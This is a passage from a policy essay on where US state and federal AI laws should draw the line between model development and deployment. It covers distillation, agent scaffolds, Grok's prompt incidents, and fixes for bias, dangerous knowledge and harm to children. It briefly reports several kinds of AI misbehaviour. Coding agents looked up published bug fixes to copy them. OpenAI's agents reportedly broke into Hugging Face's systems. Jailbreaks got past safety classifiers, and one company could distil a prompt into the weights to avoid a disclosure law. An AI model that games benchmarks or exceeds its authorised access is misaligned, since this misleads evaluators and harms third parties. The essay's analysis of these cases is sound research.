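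Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student. This is plausible, since some safeguards are filters and account controls outside the model. Refusals are part of Claude's behaviour, but a student that sees only coding problems gets few examples of them. Anthropic found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Requiring Anthropic to train Claude safely would not make the student safe. A government that wanted the student to refuse dangerous requests would have to regulate the student's developer or whoever offered it to the public.

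The developer of a teacher model can still make it harder to copy after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

### Choosing a test

The size of a change is the easiest test of who developed a fine-tuned or distilled model, but also the least reliable. The same adapter can count as a small change when it is a separate file and a large one once it is merged into the base model's weights, and two datasets of the same size can produce very different models.

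A test based on changes in a model's behaviour comes closer to what legislators care about, but it does not identify who is responsible for them. Emergent misalignment may depend on the customer's data, the laboratory's training settings and something already in the original model. A company also cannot know how much a model's behaviour has changed until it has trained and tested the model, and the result may depend on which questions it asks. The test would be more useful for deciding when someone has to repeat a safety assessment, because occasional false alarms from a sensitive test do little harm there.

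Of the three criteria, control of the objective best identifies the developer of a modified model. The developer would be whoever chose what the model should learn and ordered the training. This includes the company that fine-tunes a downloaded model, the maker of an adapter, the customer of a hosted fine-tuning service and the developer of a distilled student. The teacher's developer would not qualify, however much the student learned from the teacher. Whoever ordered the training also usually knows what the model is for, and therefore what to test.

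The test needs an exception for hosted fine-tuning, because the customer cannot do everything a developer should. Congress could make the customer responsible for its data and the intended use, and the laboratory responsible for screening the data, running the training safely and securing the weights. It could also specify that fine-tuning a model makes a company the developer of the fine-tuned version only, so a hospital group would not take on duties for the original. A user who combines two strangers' adapters would still be hard to classify, though one who then sells the result could reasonably take on a seller's duties.

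Under GAAIA, this test would classify thousands of small companies as developers. If a court treated each fine-tuned version as a new model, states could not specifically regulate how those companies trained their versions, which the test's supporters may not want. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same companies would be exempt only from new state duties in the act's three subjects, so a broad definition of developer would displace much less state law.

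## How system prompts, tools and agent scaffolds change what a model can do

A company can also change what an AI product can do without fine-tuning or distilling the model. A model cannot open a file or send a payment until someone connects it to software that can, and its success at a task depends partly on that software. This weakens the case for saying that development ends once the weights are final, which is strongest if training fixes a model's capabilities and everything added later only puts them to use.

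### Measuring an improvement in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to compare these later improvements with training. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. A researcher measures the score p of a model trained with compute C, adds the technique, measures the new score p*, and estimates C′, the training compute needed to reach p* without the technique. The gain is C′/C.

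Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations solves 40% of a set of programming problems, and 55% once a company lets it run its own code. If an unaided model would need 1.5 × 10^26 operations to solve 55%, the tool's gain is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. The first model is below the 10^26 threshold in American frontier laws, but with the tool it matches a model above the threshold, at least on this test. The laws count training compute, which the tool does not change.

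One real case is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. Toolformer's developers fine-tuned it to use the tools, with about 0.1% of the original training compute, so this case combines a change to the weights with a change to the system layer. Two other cases did not change the weights. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but took about ten times as much compute to run. An agent scaffold called LATS gave a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but took about 80 times as much compute to run.

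Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies to only one benchmark, and a tool like a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas extra training tends to help with nearly everything. The figures are out of date because developers now train models to reason step by step, so prompting them to do it would probably add much less today.

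### The same weights in different scaffolds

Researchers have since run the same models in different scaffolds, which many of them call harnesses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000. Scaffolds written for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results, the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper. Raising a model's reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

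A much larger difference appeared that December. The leaderboard's team had scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, using its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and it scored 78%. The table also lists the costs from the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

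| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42%, $169 | 78%, $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44%, $92 | 62%, $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33%, $100 | 47%, $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51%, $412 | 42%, $332 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the costs leave out discounts for reused text. The two Sonnet models used a high reasoning setting in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold may not be the only cause of the differences in those rows. After correcting grading errors, the team raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%, but the leaderboard shows no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores of 42% and 78%. The team was unsure why the gap was so large. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have hindered a stronger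 one.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. METR, a research group, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a very simple scaffold in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so there was effectively no difference. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in a METR scaffold in only 14.5%. Both products are built for work with a person present, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, if Claude Code had doubled what Opus 4.5 could do, METR would probably have seen some sign of it, so it is more likely that CORE-Agent was limiting the model.

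An agent often gets different results when it runs the same tasks twice, and most of these comparisons don't control for that variation. Liu and Han (2026) added that control in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model a single tool for typing commands. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Some cells below give results for both a first run and a rerun.

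| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 tasks | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 tasks | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 445 tasks | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest tasks | 24, 23 solved | 21, 20 solved | 27, 27 solved |

No scaffold led consistently. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as running the same scaffold again. The exceptions were particular pairings of scaffold and model. OpenCode did badly with the Qwen model, at least partly because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit. With the DeepSeek model, however, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Cost varied more. For some models the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost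 three to four times as much.

Other studies of coding agents found similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 2.7% of the variation in success to the choice among three models and 0.3% to the choice among three scaffolds. Task difficulty mattered far more than either. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that pass rates differed by up to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. A more elaborate scaffold can waste money. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed one scaffold through 35 releases on a fixed model and found that token use nearly doubled with no overall gain in results.

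A scaffold matters more when the model lacks something it needs. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time, which a long coding session soon fills. With a scaffold changed to shorten old tool results and react when the model got stuck, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Automated tuning can find smaller gains that carry over to other models. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a scaffold tuned for GPT-5.4 raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 2.3 to 10.1 points across three other models and two other reasoning settings of GPT-5.4.

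Training can still improve an agent more than scaffold changes can. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI research agents could improve a weaker agent. When a research agent could edit only the scaffold, the weaker agent's score rose from 32.9% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified and did not change on a terminal benchmark. A research agent that could change anything left the scaffold alone and changed the training, which raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 51.7%.

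This evidence partly supports drawing the line at the weights. Given a competent scaffold, a strong model's success at coding depends mostly on its training. But every scaffold in these studies already let the model run commands, so the studies provide little evidence about the effect of having tools at all, which can be very large. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark minimally and 73.4% when they connected it fully. In Liu and Han's own early runs, agents using the DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access and looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts, which let them copy a repair instead of working one out. Liu and Han then cut off web access.

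### Teams of agents in mathematics

The coding studies mostly give one agent one task, but the mathematics results of 2026 came from many copies of a model working together for days. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The agents worked for 88 hours, sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would have needed about 41 years to write as much.

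People organised much of the work. OpenAI's researchers assigned some groups of agents to prove that smooth solutions always exist and others to disprove it. After a team of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems and showed them that result. They also used Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

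We can't tell from this how much the team structure added. OpenAI was still training the model and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. It also called the model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the proof built on a method that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw rivals' unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the rivals' use of its products had helped to improve its models. To separate these causes, someone would have to test the finished model on the same problem with the same number of tokens but no team structure, and then test a weaker model with the team structure.

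Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* comes closer to such a comparison. Dozens of Claude agents tried to write a proof that a computer could check. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, stores statements separately from proofs, and lets agents search for results they can reuse. The agents finished in 11 days, using about six billion tokens. Anthropic credits the platform, and better records would fix the kind of failures it describes. But Anthropic does not say whether the model stayed the same between attempts. The later agents also inherited some of the earlier work, which makes up about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

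Google (2026) reports that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. Flash is Google's cheaper line of models, so organising agents into teams and running them for longer may partly make up for using a smaller model. The compute thresholds in American frontier laws don't count running time. The FRONTIER Act partly covers this, since adding a new feature to a frontier model can count as a substantial modification, but the resulting duty falls on the developer. A customer could build a large team of agents around a rented model without making a modification as the act defines it.

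### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Instructions can also change how a model behaves in public. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) printed xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and that Grok's system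 prompts then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a software update, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, that restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI added that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*.

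In both cases, by xAI's account, a few lines of text changed what a very large audience saw, with no retraining. But an instruction's effect depends on the model's weights, and another model given the same text might have refused. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks Grok's training probably contributed. xAI also had a reason to prefer its explanation, since a company can delete a bad instruction in minutes but may need weeks to retrain a model.

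A third Grok problem, also in July, did seem to come from training. Grok 4 often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, without being instructed to. xAI first tried to stop this after deployment by adding text to the system prompt, which left the model's weights unchanged. It also planned to change the weights, saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

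### Training a model for its scaffold

Developers also train models inside the scaffolds that the models will later use. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with the scaffold's tools, so it learns habits suited to those tools, such as a particular way of editing a file. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that different tools suit different model families, and recommended that scaffold builders adapt to those differences.

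*CoTrace* (2026) describes an experiment that improved a model's scaffold and weights in turn. The researchers started with a small open model that solved 78 of 102 command-line tasks. They changed the scaffold with the weights fixed, then trained the weights with the scaffold fixed, and kept a change only if the model gained more tasks than it lost. The model reached 88 tasks, with four of the gains coming from the scaffold and six from the weights. A version that used reinforcement learning reached 90, but scores varied by about two tasks between repeated runs, so the gap is too small to show that this version was better.

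The training data had to match the scaffold. When the researchers trained the model on 149 to 308 successful attempts per round, drawn from several candidate scaffolds, no update to the weights passed the test. Some updates passed when the researchers used 30 to 50 attempts that matched the chosen scaffold. The gains from updating the weights also did not carry over to other scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a similar finding, in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points in another. Training can fail even when the data matches the scaffold. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a weaker model's average success fell from 78.0% to 63.1% after researchers trained it to imitate a stronger model inside the same scaffold.

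This makes a state rule about scaffolds harder to classify. For example, a state might require every shopping agent to stop and ask a person before it pays. A company can comply by editing the scaffold, which is software outside the weights. But if the developer trained the model to work without interruption, the edited agent may perform badly until the developer retrains the model. Bullock's test asks whether companies can realistically comply without changing how they develop models. The state would argue that they can, because editing the scaffold is enough, and the company would argue that the drop in performance makes this unrealistic. A judge would then have to decide how large a drop is too large.

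### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation transfers the effect of a prompt into a model's weights. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2021. A developer gives the original model, with weights θ₀, a prompt s along with each user's text x, and records the probabilities it returns. The developer then trains new weights θ to return the same probabilities when the model sees x alone. In symbols, training looks for the θ that minimises the average, over many texts x, of

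KL( f_θ₀(s, x) ‖ f_θ(x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are equal.

An airline might tell its chatbot never to quote a price. In a simplified case, the bot has only two possible replies to a question about fares. With the prompt, it declines with probability 0.9 and quotes a price with probability 0.1. Without the prompt, these probabilities are reversed. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. Training the model to respond without the prompt as it does with it pushes the divergence towards zero. The company can then delete the instruction and save the cost of sending it with every request, and the chatbot will still decline to quote prices. However, the trained model may not match the prompted one on questions unlike those in the training data, and changing the rule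 later takes more training or a new prompt that overrides the trained behaviour.

Subliminal learning can also transfer a prompt's effect into a model's weights, but context distillation is designed to do this, and any company that can fine-tune a model can use it. The airline's rule can therefore be written in a system prompt, which is probably deployment under GAAIA, or trained into the weights, which a court might call development.

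A company could use that to get around a disclosure law. Suppose a state requires companies to publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots, as Grok's operator began doing after the May incident. A company could distil its prompt into the weights and have no instructions left to publish. If the state then extended the law to instructions used in training, the company could argue that the state was specifically regulating model development. A law about what the chatbot does would be harder to avoid. If a state forbade chatbots to recommend an advertiser's products without saying so, a company could comply by using a prompt or a filter. The law should therefore pass Bullock's test even for a company that chose to train the behaviour in, because the test depends on what companies could do, not on the method one company chooses.

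### A line that follows control

People who draw the line between development and deployment at the weights can accept nearly all of this evidence. They can argue that the line separates decisions that different companies control, without claiming that training alone determines what a model can do. A business that rents a closed model writes the prompt, picks the tools and decides whether a person must approve a payment. Only the developer can change the weights, but it cannot supervise every product that customers build. The essay defending GAAIA makes a similar point about chatbot companies that train no models, which is that a state regulating them is telling them to do things they can do.

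Control is also easier to prove than the source of a capability. Nobody can say how much of the Navier–Stokes proof came from training and how much from the organisation of 10,000 agents, but OpenAI should have records of who changed the weights and who wrote the prompts. xAI could trace each Grok incident to a particular change and say roughly when it was made.

The reply is weaker where one company controls both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic makes Claude and Claude Code, OpenAI makes GPT models and Codex, and xAI runs Grok on its own model. Because the same company controls every part of such a product, a judge would have to ask which part a state law concerns. The judge might go through the product component by component, as courts have done with some medical devices. Training a model and its scaffold together makes the parts harder to separate, and outsiders may not know that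 anything has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the weights behind a service without telling customers.

This kind of integration may become more common. *CORE-Bench is solved* argues that model developers have a lasting advantage over independent scaffold builders because they can fine-tune their models to work with their own scaffolds. If that is right, more of the market will move to companies that control the weights, prompts and tools, and a line between development and deployment based on control will leave more products in dispute.

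## Which harms can be fixed without retraining the model

Bullock's test depends on whether companies have a realistic alternative to retraining. ARI says they have none for bias, child safety or sexual images, while *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* says they usually have one. Researchers have tried several alternatives, and neither answer is right for every harm.

Which harms can be fixed also depends on which company has to comply. A company that rents access to a closed model can change only the system around it. If a company has downloaded the weights, it can also fine-tune them or alter the model's calculations as it runs, but only the original developer can change what the model read in pre-training.

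### Bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) gave language models 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the details that signalled race or gender, such as the name, so any gap in interview rates had to come from those details. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a long statement of fairness principles.

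With nothing else in the prompt, the instructions worked, and the gaps were about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gaps grew to as much as 12 points. They consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description.

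Small changes to the prompt had effects an employer could not easily have predicted. Three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models for reasons first removed the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. An employer could therefore test its prompt, find no bias, and then discriminate after adding one ordinary sentence.

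Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's activations. They ran each model on artificial examples that differed by race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the groups along that direction. As the model runs, software replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

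where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. Suppose one group averages 3 on this measure and the other averages 1. The midpoint is 2, and after the edit every activation measures exactly 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. But the researchers tested the edit on only four open-weight models, all now old, and compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women.

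This kind of edit changes the calculation of f_θ(x) partway through but leaves the input x and the weights θ the same, so it is neither retraining nor ordinary product design. It fits GAAIA's definition of a model awkwardly, because the function changes while the weights don't. If a company edits a model that is already on the market, a state that calls the edit deployment has the better argument, because nobody has trained anything or modified a weight.

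ARI is therefore right that prompts are a poor fix for hiring bias, but wrong that nobody can fix it after training. The second claim is closer to true for a hiring company that rents a closed model, because it cannot access the model's activations. The company could switch models, ask the developer to offer the edit, or have people make the hiring decisions.

Karvonen and Marks also found unequal treatment in commercial models by comparing matched résumés. They did not need the training records, which ARI considers the only evidence of such treatment. The models' written reasons did not reveal the unequal treatment. In one test, changing the race or gender signal reversed the decision on 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. A regulator would need the employer's real prompts, because a test without them would have found almost nothing, but a state can demand them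 from the employer.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

There is good evidence that developers can limit a model's dangerous knowledge during pre-training in a way that nobody can easily match later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) rechecked some of them. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents.

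The researchers tested the filtered models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. On one version of the test, the models did no better than guessing, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. This resistance matters most for models with published weights, which other companies will fine-tune for innocent reasons.

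In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering worked better as models grew, which is encouraging, although the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

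Developers may be able to make unwanted knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained a model against the unwanted medical text during pre-training. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone.

However, filtering leaves a large gap, because it stops a model from recalling a fact but not from using one that appears in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put them to models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the processing of dangerous subjects made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

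*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, also warns that search tools can restore knowledge that was left out of training. A company that adds web search to a filtered model may undo part of the developer's work without changing the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could also restore the missing knowledge deliberately at the system layer, by giving only trusted users a database of it.

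### Filtering the conversation instead

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and block dangerous conversations. Anthropic does this with classifiers that check what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

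*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three newer ones. People tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted a serious failure when an attack worked on more than five questions.

| Design | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
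|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers (2025) | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Check on the model's activations first, then a classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, an impressive reduction from earlier designs. The gain in safety is encouraging but less certain, because it rests on very few failures. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, and would have found about four at the 2025 design's rate.

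Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the researchers' own comparison, the 2025 design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

These low rates depend on where a company sets the boundary. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic later cut these diversions by about 85% by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. The system still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. A filter that stops dangerous answers can also block many useful ones, and removing knowledge in training causes a similar loss.

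A company can change a filter quickly and apply it to some users but not others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, after researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier in under three weeks. The classifier blocked the reported method over 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic offered a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

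The filters are also models, and Anthropic made some of them by fine-tuning a small version of Claude. Because GAAIA covers "any" model, a company might argue that a state requiring better filters is regulating their development. This argument is weak if the law requires only that the company's product have a working filter, because the company could buy one.

A company that rents a model gets the developer's filters and can add its own classifier to check the text. It cannot use the design in the table that needs the least compute, because that design reads the model's activations, which the company cannot access. Anyone who downloads published weights runs them without the developer's filters and has to supply new ones.

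Under Bullock's test, the result for a state law requiring developers to prevent help with biological weapons could therefore depend on whether the developer publishes its model's weights. The developer of a closed model could comply by adding a filter, so the law would probably survive as applied to that developer. A developer that publishes its weights could comply only through training or by withholding the weights, so it would have a much better claim that the state is regulating development.

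### Chatbots and children

Even a company that rents its model can add age checks and crisis referrals. The chatbot's replies are harder to control from outside the model, and a change to the model itself seems to have helped a great deal with them.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, up from 27% for the previous version. The share of acceptable answers about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Scores on tests of whether the chatbot avoids encouraging emotional dependence rose from 51% to 98%, according to OpenAI's technical report.

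OpenAI calls the update a new model, so it presumably changed the weights. OpenAI chose hard test cases, set its own standard for a good answer, and did not limit the tests to children. Experts found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, a more modest gain. The scores compare two versions of the model, so we can't tell from them whether the old version with a better prompt or filter would have done as well.

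Filtering the training data would probably help less with self-harm than with weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. Encouraging self-harm is mostly a tendency, which developers usually address in post-training. A company that has downloaded the weights could also try to address it by fine-tuning.

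Signs of distress are also harder to filter for than weapons questions, because they may be spread over many messages. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries" for conversations about self-harm or harm to others. If these are notes that the model receives along with the conversation, as the name suggests, they change the model's input, x, but not its weights. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so they don't seem to make ordinary answers much worse.

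None of these results covers how often an age check mistakes a child for an adult. That error rate matters because special rules for children protect only the children a company identifies.

Even the updated GPT-5 failed 9% of the suicide tests. A state that required chatbots to be incapable of encouraging self-harm would therefore be requiring something OpenAI had not achieved by retraining.

### Sexual images of real people

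The studies above tested models on text, so they give only indirect evidence on ARI's claim about images. For example, OpenAI's score on sexual content involving minors rose from 90.6% to 95.9% with the October update, but that test also used text.

To make a sexual image of a particular person, a model must be able to produce sexual images in general and must have a likeness of that person. A developer can try to weaken the general ability by removing sexual material from the training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer removing both sexual material and sensitive personal information from its training data. This shows that such filtering is practical, but not how well it works.

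Removing a person's photographs from the training data is less promising. Most victims are not famous, and the likeness usually comes from a photograph that a user supplies. Filtering the training data cannot remove material that arrives later in the context, as in the test with biology abstracts.

The company running an image service handles both the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, so it can refuse to make sexual images from photographs of real people, even if it rents a model capable of making them. Enforcement depends on filters, which may miss some prohibited images and block some permitted ones. If someone runs published weights privately, no company can apply the rule. The state would then have to rely on the developer's training choices or punish the person who makes or shares the image.

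### When only some companies can use a fix

A state law usually binds every seller of a product, but sellers have different tools for changing a model's behavior. Suppose a state limits the racial gap in interview rates to three percentage points when employers use hiring software. A seller that has downloaded a model's weights could probably comply by editing the model's activations, but one that rents a closed model would have to rely on prompts, which may fail, or find another model.

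A judge would have to decide whether compliance is "realistic" when only some sellers can manage it. The state could argue, much as Justice Souter did in his lone dissent in the vehicle-fleet case, that a renter chose its supplier and can choose another. The renter could not use the impossibility defense that generic drug makers have used, because its contract, not federal law, stops it from changing the product.

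In the table, "needs the weights" marks a fix that a company renting access cannot make for itself.

| Harm | Fix at the system layer | Fix in training | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring | Anti-bias prompts; edits to activations as the model runs (needs the weights) | Fine-tuning against bias (usually needs the weights) | Prompts failed in realistic tests. Edits cut gaps below 2.5 points in four open models. Karvonen and Marks did not test retraining. |
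| Dangerous knowledge, closed model | Classifiers on questions and answers; the cheapest design needs the weights | Filtering the pre-training data (original developer only) | Classifiers blocked most attacks at low cost, but a cautious setting blocks much legitimate science. |
| Dangerous knowledge, published weights | Filters only where the company running the model adds them | Filtering the pre-training data (original developer only) | Filtering resisted far more fine-tuning than later safeguards, but did not stop a model using supplied information. |
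| Chatbots harming children | Age checks, parental controls, crisis referrals, filters | Post-training on sensitive conversations (needs the weights) | A model update greatly improved OpenAI's own test scores. Those tests did not measure age checks or compare filters with retraining. |
| Sexual images of real people | Checks on uploaded photographs and finished images | Removing sexual material from the training data (original developer only) | Only indirect evidence from text models. Removing a person's photographs cannot stop a model using one that a user supplies. |

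## Internal use, testing and updates after release

GAAIA defines development as work on a model before its deployment, which is easiest to apply if deployment happens once. But a laboratory may use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or never release it. It may also let outsiders test the model on live systems, and continue training it after release, even on user interactions from earlier the same day. Some of the retraining that makes chatbots safer reaches people as an update to a product they already use, as OpenAI's October 2025 changes to GPT-5 did.

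### Models that stay inside the laboratory

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) illustrates how much work laboratories now give their own models. By mid-August, its research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

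At the start of the year the median researcher had used coding agents only modestly. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, and researchers had them do more technical troubleshooting and monitor more training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote.

These figures do not separate released models from unreleased ones, but OpenAI runs both. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, most of the activity was driven by IM1, an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

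California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define deployment as giving a third party access, so OpenAI could use IM1 to do research for years without deploying it. Under GAAIA's looser definition, OpenAI might have deployed IM1 on the day its staff began using it. If a court read GAAIA to require third-party access too, the period "prior to its deployment" would never end for a model that only its developer uses, and a state could never specifically regulate the developer's work on it.

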